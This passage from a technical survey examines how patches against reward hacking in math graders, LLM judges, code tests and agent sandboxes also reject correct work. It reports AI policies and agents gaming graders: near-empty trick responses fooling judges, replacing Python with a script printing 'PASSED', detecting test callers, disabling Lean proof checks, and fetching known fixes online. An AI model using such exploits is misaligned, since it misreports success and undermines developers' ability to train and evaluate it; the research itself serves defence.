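Xin attributes 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures to spacing and punctuation, and concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematical grammar. The test design inflates that share, because half of the pairs were spacing and punctuation rewrites. The configuration rejected sets about as often (37.5%, against 37.2% for spacing and punctuation), but only 634 of the pairs involved sets. Real policies don't produce these forms in the same proportions, so none of the percentages estimates the false negative rate in a training run. The results are more useful as a list of forms to check for.

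### How often real answers fail

Huang and colleagues measured rejections on real model outputs. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets, collected two responses to each problem, and used GPT-4o to check whether each final answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators. They ran three rule-based graders on the responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model.

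On maths, at least 99% of the answers that the graders accepted were correct. The share of correct answers that they accepted was lower:

| Grader | Average of four maths sets | Hardest maths set for the graders | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly text matching | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The 14% false negative rate that the paper highlights therefore describes the simplest of the three graders. The two that can parse LaTeX reject about half as many correct answers. The rejected answers included 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was written as "n choose 4". On science questions, whose answers are less uniform, Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers.

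Math-Verify rejected 8% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek models that reason at length, and a smaller share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, on which the rules make more mistakes. They compared finished models and didn't follow one policy through training. If the same pattern holds during training, an equivalence rule that seems harmless on a policy's early responses will reject a larger share of its correct answers as the policy improves.

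Huang and colleagues' remedy was a hybrid grader in which a language model rechecks the answers the rules reject, as in TinyV. On DeepscaleR, one of the four maths sets, adding an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters cut the false negative rate from 6.5% to 3.2%, and 98.6% of accepted answers were still correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on that set. At its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 57.3% on six maths tests with the hybrid grader and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. The hybrid grader increased training time by 25.7%.

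In science, where Math-Verify rejects far more answers, the gain was 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. The test has only 198 questions, so the gain is about seven questions. It is in the same direction as the maths result, but its size is uncertain.

The hybrid grader became less reliable when the researchers trained its second stage to recognise more correct answers. The fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to earn rewards with nearly empty or meaningless responses. Its best average was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone, and on a second dataset it reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% under the rules alone. In another run, the second stage was xVerify, a model that judges answers without writing out its reasoning, and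 the policy didn't exploit it.

### Judges trained to resist tricks

A language model that grades responses is often called a judge. When a judge accepts meaningless responses, the obvious patch is to train it on more examples that it should reject. This could also make it more likely to reject correct responses.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) recognised this risk in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had found that many judges often accepted very short trick responses that contained no answer. To fix this, they labelled the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A judge trained on the mixture accepted 0.1% of the trick responses on average, compared with 1.1% for a judge trained from the same starting model on the ordinary examples alone.

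They checked for a bias towards rejection by comparing the two judges on normal responses. On 500 responses, agreement with human graders was almost the same, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.90 for the hardened judge and 0.91 for the other. On VerifyBench, a public test for judges, the hardened judge was 94.5% accurate and the other 95.0%. On a harder version of that test, the hardened judge scored 84.4% and the other 82.5%. These results make a large loss of correct answers unlikely, but they combine both kinds of error, so a judge could reject a few more correct answers, accept a few fewer incorrect ones, and still get the same score. The study doesn't give a separate false negative rate.

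Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, which then contained only the response and the reference. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this reduced the share of trick responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 87.6% to zero. They recommend it for maths but warn that other subjects often need the question. The comparison covers only false positives. Even in maths, the judge sometimes needs the question to recognise a correct answer. If the question asks for a number of minutes and the reference is "3 hours", then 180 is correct, but the judge can't establish that from "180" and "3 hours" alone.

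In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for short strings that made judges accept bad responses, then hardened the judges by training them on 10,000 examples, half of which were correct answers. In the main comparison, which covered three judges, the hardened versions accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers.

A narrower version of the patch, with training examples that drew on only five attack strings, did much worse at recognising correct answers. With it, Omni-Judge, a model built to grade maths, accepted just 83.5% of them. It also accepted only 1.25% of unfamiliar attack strings, the lowest rate of any version Li and colleagues tried on that judge. Choosing by attack success rate alone would therefore have meant picking the version that rejected one correct answer in six. With ten strings from a wider range of attack types, the judge accepted 4% of the unfamiliar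 attacks and every correct answer.

The paper acknowledges that even the good results have a limited scope. The correct answers in the test were reference answers presented in the same style as in the judge's training examples, so the results don't show whether a hardened judge would still accept 12/36 when the reference is 1/3.

Li and colleagues' evidence on freely written answers comes from training a small Qwen model on MATH problems. Hardening the judge reduced wrongly rewarded responses from an average of 655 to 42 per run, out of 8,000. The share of correct responses rose from 15.4% to 19.0%, so in these runs blocking the exploits helped the policy more than any additional false negatives hurt it. But Li and colleagues didn't report how many correct responses the judge rejected, and their correctness check looked only for the reference's text or a matching number, so it would have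 missed many correct answers in other forms.

A judge can reject nearly all wrong answers and still be a poor grader. Gupta and Joshi mention that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J was 0.59, lower than that of a grader that makes each kind of error 20% of the time.

### Rewards and penalties for format

Some developers reward or penalize format separately, in addition to requiring it for extraction. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, which had learned to predict text but had no prior reinforcement learning. They compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 for the wrong format, and found that the penalty could make training collapse. They concluded that rigid format rewards discourage exploration and lower the performance a model can reach,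 especially if the model is bad at following instructions to begin with.

A format penalty can reverse the learning signal. Suppose a boxed answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and any unboxed answer earns −1. In a group of eight attempts, two are correct but unboxed, two are incorrect but boxed, and four are incorrect and unboxed. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two boxed wrong answers get an advantage of +1.73, and everything else gets −0.58, including both correct answers. With a reward for correctness alone, the two correct answers would get +1.73.

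A reward for correctness alone can still contain a strict format rule. The reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) checks only the text between two answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. The penalty in the example goes further and scores such an answer below some wrong ones. The Open-Reasoner-Zero prompt described the format, and even the untrained base model usually followed it. The policy then learned the format quickly without a separate reward for it.

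The damage also depends on the model, as Egashira and colleagues' results for OLMo and Qwen showed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues (2025) in which the grader's false negatives depended on format. The policy scored 20.4 with ordinary training and 31.2 when the training program estimated the false negative rate and adjusted the updates for it.

None of this directly shows that format rules reduce exploration. A lower score could also come from the lost rewards for correct answers, and a policy can explore many solution methods while always putting the result in a box. Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone writing a patch, since under either one a format rule should do more harm when the policy rarely produces the required format.

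### Choosing a less costly patch

If a patch adds a format requirement, the prompt should state it. Otherwise the policy has to discover the rule by trial and error, and if it never complies, none of its groups provide a learning signal. The instruction also has to suit the model. Zeng and colleagues gave their weaker models simpler prompts, because complex ones often made training unstable.

The grader should also record format and correctness separately. If the log distinguishes "no box found" from "wrong answer", a developer can see at once when a new extraction rule has caused a drop in reward. A second, more lenient extractor can estimate how many of the unboxed answers were correct. Its results needn't affect the reward, so it doesn't create a new exploit.

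GRPO can magnify a format bonus, even a small one that looks safer than a penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and putting the answer in a box adds 0.1. In a group with no correct answers, the rewards differ only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the bonus's size, so if four of the eight attempts have a box, each of those four gets an advantage of +1.00, the same as if they alone had solved the problem. A developer can prevent this by giving the bonus only to correct answers.

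It makes sense to fix the parser before narrowing an equivalence rule. Removing a stray full stop, handling both LaTeX commands for a fraction, or repairing a crash on 12/36 doesn't make any wrong answer acceptable. Once the parser works, the patch can target the wrong values that the exploit relies on. For example, the cascade that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 could require an exact value whenever the reference is a whole number and keep its tolerance for other answers. In Xin's test, Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected every off-by-one answer and accepted every unreduced fraction, so a grader can block that error without rejecting equivalent forms.

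## Adding tests and restrictions to code and agent tasks

Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, so code graders rely on tests. When an exploit passes the tests, developers usually add a test that it fails. They also restrict what the policy may do while it works, for example by cutting off its internet access. Both the added tests and the restrictions can exclude correct work.

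### How an added test rejects correct code

Sometimes the test is wrong. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. A language model wrote a test asserting that Django's escape function decodes HTML entities. The function encodes them, so every correct repair fails the test.

A test can also require behaviour that the task never stated. The task sympy-18199 comes from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The description mentions one of them, but the tests check all three. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

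Other tests depend on details of one implementation. In pylint-4551, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the reference solution created. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a solution whose function does the same job under another name fails with an import error.

In the extreme case, the tests contradict the description and no honest solution can pass. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) call such tasks conflicted. They collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent GitHub repositories.

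Test writers can easily copy the reference by accident when they run it on some input and record its output as the expected one. Rajan's data on 873 patches shows how much correct work this could reject. The patches had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model, although their code differed from the reference. On inputs chosen to probe the change, 530 of them gave a different result from the reference at least once. For 361 of these, the difference appeared only on inputs that the task description didn't cover. A model reviewed the other 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

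Tests that required the reference's behaviour on every probed input would have rejected all 530 patches to catch those 60. Nobody reviewed the 361, so some of them may be wrong too. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the description more closely than the reference did.

### How test errors multiply

Many code graders give a reward only if the program passes every test, so one bad test is enough to reject a correct program. The risk grows with the number of tests.

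In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic programming-contest problems, which come without known answers. To get the expected output for each test, they ran several model-written solutions and took the most common result. They checked this method on 500 real contest problems with known outputs. With eight solutions per problem, it gave the wrong output for 5.27% of the tests.

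If the errors are independent, a correct program passes n tests with probability 0.9473ⁿ.

| Number of tests | Chance that a correct program passes all | Average fraction it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 76% | 95% |
| 10 | 58% | 95% |
| 20 | 34% | 95% |
| 50 | 7% | 95% |

A wrong expected output fails every correct program for that problem, so the middle column applies to whole problems rather than individual attempts. With ten tests, correct programs would never earn reward on 42% of the problems. An incorrect program could still earn it by making the same mistake as the solutions that voted.

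Assuming that test errors are independent probably overstates the loss. If most of the voting solutions misread a problem, they will get many of its tests wrong together. In the extreme case, all the bad tests would belong to 5.27% of the problems, and the loss would stay at 5.27% however many tests each problem had. The solutions do seem to share mistakes, because doubling their number from 8 to 16 raised the accuracy of the vote only from 94.7% to 95.1%. For ten tests, then, the loss is probably between 5% and 42% of problems. The error rate may be higher on synthetic problems, though. In a human audit of 150 of them, 12.7% of the voted outputs were wrong before a final round of filtering.

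Wu and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, which limits the damage from wrong tests. Suppose a problem has 20 tests, one of them wrong. Of eight attempts, four are correct and pass 19 tests, and four are incorrect and pass 12. All-or-nothing grading gives all eight a reward of 0, so the group provides no learning signal. Fractional grading gives the correct attempts 0.95 and the incorrect ones 0.60. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.00 and −1.00, the same as with a perfect grader.

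The same leniency weakens a test added to stop an exploit. An exploit that passes the 20 old tests but fails the new one still scores 20/21, or 0.95. If the other seven attempts in the group are honest failures that each pass 12 of the 21 tests, the exploit receives an advantage of +2.65. A developer could make the new test compulsory and grade the others by the fraction passed. The main risk of rejecting a correct program outright would then come from that one test, which a person can check by hand.

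### Tests that models write

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block exploits on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then ran the tests on the reference solutions. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed and 6 gave no usable result, so 61.9% of the 105 tests with usable results were faulty. Adding any of those 65 to a grader would have made it reject the reference solution.

In a separate run without this check, a judge model approved tests that also failed on the reference. Rajan examined six of them and found a specific mistake in each. One was the test for Django's escape function. Another passed the same argument twice, and a third created a record in one database and tried to rename it in another. A fourth expected success from a function that raises an error by design.

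The judge marked 7 of the 8 exploitable tasks as repaired in this run, but when Rajan ran the tests on the references and the exploits, only 1 of the 7 repairs worked. These figures are from the paper's November 2026 version and replace the June version's count of 9 repairs in 11 tasks, which relied on the judge's assessment.

Over four runs of the experiment, 61 of the tests the judge approved could be checked by running them. Of these, 31 worked, 14 failed on the reference solution, and 16 passed on both the reference solution and the exploit. Those 16 tests didn't block the exploit, so rejecting any correct work would have had no benefit.

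Eight tasks is a small sample, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public training set, a later version of the pipeline produced a test that the reference passed and the wrong patch failed.

A test that accepts the reference solution can still reject other correct solutions. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents, about a third of which were correct. They had 12 agent configurations write tests for each task. For full marks on a task, the tests had to fail on the original faulty program, pass on the reference, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one.

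The best configuration did this on 9.21% of the tasks. Its tests accepted the reference patch on 59.3% of tasks but accepted all the correct patches on only 28.6%. So on at least 30% of the tasks, they accepted the reference but rejected at least one other correct patch.

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | J, at least | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
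| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 0.51 | 5.5% |

J is calculated here from the two acceptance rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most incorrect patches and earned full marks most often, but they had the lowest J of the three because they also rejected half of the correct patches. Under the theory of random errors, they would give the weakest learning signal.

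In one case, the Caddy web server failed to start when its default_bind setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also required an error when the setting was empty, which the task did not require, so it rejected a correct patch. The same test did not check the order of the addresses, although the official tests do, and it accepted an incorrect patch.

The 9.21% is not the share of usable test suites. To get full marks, a suite had to judge every patch correctly, with an average of 133 patches per task, and Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks that test writers found easy. Patches also counted as correct if they passed the official tests, which have faults too.

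### How often existing tests reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks come from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a software project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) explains that these tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change. A developer who adds a test may therefore start from a suite that already rejects some correct programs.

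In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked unstated behaviour in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other problems.

These were hard tasks, and tests that reject correct work make a task look hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. The first two faults affected about 75 tasks, which is about 15% of the benchmark's 500 even if none of the unaudited tasks had them.

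Models can sometimes solve overly strict tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. A developer who looks only for tasks with a pass rate of zero would miss such a task.

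The July audit covered SWE-bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4%). Human reviewers counted 249 (34.1%), and OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little. The pipeline found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and it was the reviewers' most common label for 9.4%. Excluding those tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, all of which can cause correct work to fail.

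### What the repairs changed

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging suspected faults, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the main audits.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
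| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Fault in the grading setup or container | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Only some of the 480 changes involved tests that were too strict. The largest row includes 223 tasks whose only individual change was to grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests. The first two rows are the clearest measure of strictness, and they total 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, which is close to the figure from OpenAI's audit.

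One task asked for a scan of installed macOS applications. When an application's name was unreadable, the description implied reporting "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". No agent had solved the task before the engineers added the missing rule to the description, but all five systems tested afterwards solved it.

In other cases the grader failed before it could run the tests. Some correct patches edited a sample file that the hidden tests also needed to edit. The old grader couldn't apply its own changes to that file, so it failed the attempt. This happened in 44 runs from two models before the grader was repaired, and in none afterward.

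Claude Opus 5 passed all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one system solved each task. But removing unfair requirements doesn't make the remaining tests thorough. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired benchmark's tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do jobs on a command line. The benchmark's makers had reviewed the tasks by hand and tested them for exploits before release. In 16 of the repaired tasks, the instructions did not match the grader. Changes in outside software or websites had broken 12 tasks, and 8 had faulty environments or too few resources. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

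On two of these tasks, only the tests changed. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on polyglot-c-py and from 5% to 67% on polyglot-rust-c. If the agents' work was about equally good before and after the repair, the old tests rejected more than 90% of correct attempts. Other repairs made grading stricter. On overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the grader with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted wrong ones. Fixing the build lowered the pass rate from 53% to 37%.

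The two projects disagree about how to repair a mismatch. Dan and colleagues change the description and leave the tests alone, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. If the tests are at fault, they discard the task. Buchanan and colleagues more often change the test, arguing that describing what the grader expects gives away part of the solution. For a mismatch caused by an exploit patch, changing the test seems the better default, since the test is newer and the original description may have been fine.

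### Banning functions and suspicious code

A ban is easy to write because the grader only has to search the submission for a forbidden word. One exploit in Rajan's audit checked which functions had called it and applied the fix only if one of them was a known test. A patch could ban inspect, the Python module that programs commonly use for this check, but honest programs also use it to read a function's parameters. Renaming the test functions at grading time would defeat the exploit without banning anything.

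Another exploit involved Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The attacker defined a custom tactic, a small program that helps build a proof, and used it to turn off the final check. A ban on custom tactics would also reject legitimate proofs that define their own. Rechecking the finished proof in a separate process would be more precise.

Dan and colleagues inspect patches for several signs of forgery, such as a large new folder that imitates an outside library or an instruction to replace a library with a local copy. These signs are reasonable grounds for a closer look, but rejecting patches automatically because of them would be riskier. Legitimate projects also use local copies of libraries, for instance when they consist of several modules that depend on one another.

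No one seems to have measured how much honest work such bans exclude. The amount will depend on the task, because a forbidden function may be irrelevant to one problem and essential to another.

### Grading in a clean environment

An agent can tamper with a grader that runs on the machine the agent has just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". They now save the agent's code changes, apply them to a fresh copy of the environment and run the tests there.

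Saving only the code changes discards everything else the agent did. This removes a forged library, but also a legitimately installed one that the solution needs. It may be fair to require that a repair to a software project be entirely in the code. But in many terminal tasks, the agent's job is to configure a server or install a program, so the discarded machine state is the work that should be graded.

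Resetting test files can cause a similar problem. The V2 grader restores sample data that an agent has changed, but it makes exceptions for six reference solutions that need to change such data. Without these exceptions, it could undo part of a correct solution. Because the exceptions are based on the reference solutions, this could still happen on another task if a correct solution needs to change sample data but the reference doesn't.

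A clean environment can also prevent false negatives. In 13 trials where the agent and grader shared a container, the agent rebuilt a software component using a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. The grader then crashed, and the attempts counted as failures. In a fresh container, the grader would normally have used the original component.

### Blocking the network and the project history

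Tasks based on public software often have a known fix on the internet, and agents look for it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit for the coding software company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Jain then removed the projects' version history and blocked all internet access except to package registries, where programs download libraries. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

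Most of the drop on this benchmark seems to come from lost access to the fixes, rather than from honest work that needed the internet. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, and its score should have fallen further if they had made many tasks impossible to solve honestly.

Jain's result applies to a network block with an exception for libraries. Dan and colleagues use a stricter block that lets the agent contact only the server running its model, so an honest agent can't install a missing library or look up current documentation. They added details about the environment, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a library, to five task descriptions. They also reopen the network during grading because 32 tasks download something then. If the block had also applied to the grader, these tasks could have failed whatever the agent did.

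The project history also has legitimate uses, since an agent can learn from earlier commits why the code was written as it was. Jain's setup hides all of it from the agent. SWE-bench's maintainers have since chosen a narrower patch that removes only future commits, which contain the fix.

Jain considers these restrictions suitable for tasks from public history, but not for every task. If a policy is supposed to learn to search documentation or investigate an old change, a full block removes part of that training.

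### Time limits

Time limits stop agents from searching endlessly for an exploit and save computing power, but they also exclude correct methods that take longer. In Buchanan and colleagues' count of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% to 68%, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools).

Many of those attempts could have succeeded with more time. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

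In their repairs, Buchanan and colleagues allow at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the tests need. This ensures that the job is possible, but the reference solution's running time doesn't include the time it takes to find a solution. A training limit based on the reference alone could be far too short for a policy that has to explore.

How a grader treats runs that reach the time limit also matters. In the evaluation of SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit. Dan and colleagues graded the code as it stood then, and 65 of the runs passed. If the grader had given a zero to every run that reached the limit, it would have rejected all 65.

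## Checking a patch before it goes into training

A patch can stop its exploit and still fail correct work because of a bad test, a banned function or a missing file. A developer can find many of these faults beforehand by running correct work through the patched grader. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Record the honest pass rate under the current grader.
2. Run the reference solution under the patched grader.
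3. Replay a stored set of varied correct solutions.
4. Let a fresh solver attempt the task.
5. Review whether the patch changes what counts as done.
6. Accept the patch or go back to the last good grader.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, describes a shorter process in which its developers attacked their own graders, then tested each new check against the attack and the reference solutions.

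### The honest pass rate before the patch

An honest pass rate of 65% after a patch means little unless the developer knows the rate before it. The first step is to have solvers attempt the tasks under the current grader and to keep their submissions and scores. The solvers should include the policy about to be trained, since the patched grader will score its work, and at least one other model, because models write correct solutions differently.

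If the patch changes only the hidden grader, the developer can rescore the stored submissions with the patched version. Zhong and colleagues did this on KernelBench, reasoning that a solver that never sees the grader's code or verdicts would have submitted the same programs under either version. Apart from timing noise, any change in the score then comes from the patch. A patch to the agent's environment, such as a network block, requires new attempts because the agent may work differently under it.

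Some rejected submissions contain honest mistakes, so finding the false negatives also requires reviewing the rejections. Harbor, the project behind the agent benchmark Harbor-Index, uses a judge model for this. The judge works in a fresh copy of the task's environment, reads the attempt and the grader's output, and labels each verdict as a true pass, false pass, true fail, or false fail. Reviewers repaired the faulty tasks, and the team repeated the audit until the set of tasks was stable.

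In the final 1,414 runs, the judge found 9 that had gamed the grader and 39 false negatives caused by faulty graders or infrastructure. Harbor points out that about 97% of the verdicts were correct. But the tasks were very hard, so nearly all the runs were honest failures and only 134 were genuine successes. If all 39 false negatives contained correct work, the false negative rate was 39 of 173, or 23%.

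### What the reference solution can catch

Running the tests on the reference solution takes little compute and no model. It catches plainly broken tests, like the 61.9% of model-written tests in Rajan's audit that rejected the reference. The developer should also run the tests on the unsolved task, where they should fail.

One run isn't enough to check a test whose results vary. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a stricter check for coding tasks, in which the outcomes before and after applying the reference patch must stay the same across eight reruns. This removes most very unstable tests but misses many mildly unstable ones. A test that wrongly fails 25% of the time has a 10% chance of passing this check, and one that wrongly fails 5% of the time has a 66% chance.

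The reference is also only one correct solution to the task. In Lu and colleagues' study, the model-written test for a task on the Caddy web server accepted the reference but only 49.1% of the other correct patches.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 training tasks whose tests had all failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference. A language model with access to the tests, the reference and a command line judged that the tests for 4,028 tasks were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing. In another 1,233 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention. Together, these are 29% of the audited tasks. They had ordinary tests, not exploit patches, but checking a patch only against the faulty program and the reference would let similar faults through.

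### How KernelBench lost every honest solution

Zhong and colleagues built a loop that hardens graders automatically. One language model, the hacker, looks for a way to earn reward without doing the task. A second, the fixer, patches the grader against what the hacker found. A third, the solver, attempts the task legitimately, and the loop keeps the patch only if the solver passes. On KernelBench, they used the reference solution in place of the solver to save time.

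They ran the loop on 100 tasks for about a day, with a shared pool that let a patch for one task reach the others. Then, for one task, they tested several versions of the grader on the same stored programs. These included 49 honest programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 by Claude Opus 4.7, and 49 attacks by each model. An honest program passed if it was correct and ran at least half as fast as the reference.

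| Version of the grader | Attacks accepted, Gemini | Attacks accepted, Opus | Honest pass rate, Gemini | Honest pass rate, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% | 22% |
| Iteration 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, after relaxation | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The final grader also stopped all 133 attacks in which Gemini followed published exploits, 62% of which had worked on the original.

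To stop submissions from inspecting the grader, the fixer disabled a part of Python that load_inline also needs. This function, from the machine-learning library PyTorch, compiles custom code for graphics processors, and the task instructions show it as the usual way to write a solution. Legitimate submissions that called load_inline failed after the patch. The reference solution never calls it, so it still passed and did not reveal the damage.

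The loop briefly fixed the problem at iteration 11. The fixer was only importing patches from the shared pool, but it tested the result on a small load_inline program of its own. The program failed, so the fixer narrowed the patch, and Gemini's honest pass rate recovered to 94%. In the next two iterations, the fixer again imported the broad version from tasks where no one had run this test, and the rate returned to zero.

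Opus recovered to only 22% at iteration 11 because the grader had a second fault: it now ran each measured call in a new thread, a separate line of execution within the program. Opus's programs often set up their own connection to a library for matrix calculations, which stopped working when the thread changed. Gemini's programs usually relied on PyTorch's shared connection, which kept working. A developer who tested this version with Gemini alone would have approved a grader that rejected most of Opus's programs.

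After the run, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer the final grader, one honest program that failed, and the error output, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the program pass. A single call removed both faults. The pass rates for honest programs rose to 98% and 92%, and no attack succeeded.

The same relaxation had a very different effect on the grader from iteration 5. Before the change, that grader rejected all of Gemini's unhinted attacks, but it also rejected all the honest programs. After the change, it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest programs and 61% of the attacks. The attacks had been failing for the same reason as the honest programs, so their earlier 0% acceptance rate was little evidence about the defences.

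All these scores come from task 001, square matrix multiplication. The 100 tasks share a grader design, so the faults probably affected other tasks too. But programs for other calculations may depend on functions that none of these 99 honest programs used, and the 98% and 92% figures don't cover those functions.

### Replaying varied solutions

A replay runs earlier correct solutions through the patched grader. It needs no new model calls, and it catches patches that reject a method the reference solution doesn't use. A stored program that called load_inline would have exposed the first KernelBench fault, and one with its own library connection would have exposed the second.

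*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much varied solutions add to the reference check, using tests that six model configurations had written for 50 coding tasks. In 49.3% of cases, the tests failed on the unsolved task and accepted the reference. That share fell to 38.1% when the tests also had to accept five other correct solutions, and to 37.3% with seven. About a quarter of the test suites that had passed the reference check therefore rejected at least one of the seven alternatives, and the first five exposed nearly all of those suites. Li and colleagues had selected solutions that differed in program structure, and five near-copies would probably have exposed fewer.

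A small set of correct solutions can easily miss a narrow fault in a patch. If the patch rejects one in ten correct approaches, 11 independently chosen solutions have a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of all passing.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added a step to the hacker-fixer loop that replays stored solutions against each patch. They built the stored set from reference solutions and earlier attempts by weaker models. They kept an attempt only if it passed again when replayed and they had checked that it wasn't an exploit. Without the exploit check, a stored exploit would cause the loop to reject every patch that blocked it. They added new honest solutions to the set as the loop produced them.

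### Letting a fresh solver try

A stored set contains only approaches that someone has already collected. A fresh solver that sees the original instructions, but not the grader or the reference, may find a new approach.

This happened in the pytorch-model-cli task, where the agent has to write a command-line program that classifies images. The hacker found a way to give the right answers without looking at the images. The fixer added checks on the image content and also shortened the list of files that the loop copies from the agent's workspace to the grader. All 11 stored solutions passed. A fresh solver then wrote a valid program that failed because it depended on cli_tool.py, which wasn't on the list. The fixer added the file to the list and kept the new checks. The 11 stored solutions and another fresh attempt then all passed.

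When a fresh attempt fails, the cause may be the patch or an ordinary mistake. To help the fixer tell them apart, Zeng and colleagues run a second solver that can read the grader's code. If it succeeds honestly where the first failed, the grader may require something that isn't in the instructions. The second result is only feedback and can't get the patch accepted.

A single successful attempt is weak evidence that a patch is safe. If a solver normally passes 90% of the time and a patch rejects 30% of correct approaches at random, the solver still passes 63% of the time. Zeng and colleagues' fixer gets up to four tries at each exploit. If all four patches had this fault and one fresh attempt were the only check on each, there would be a 98% chance that at least one patch passed.

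### A solver in the loop on Terminal-Bench

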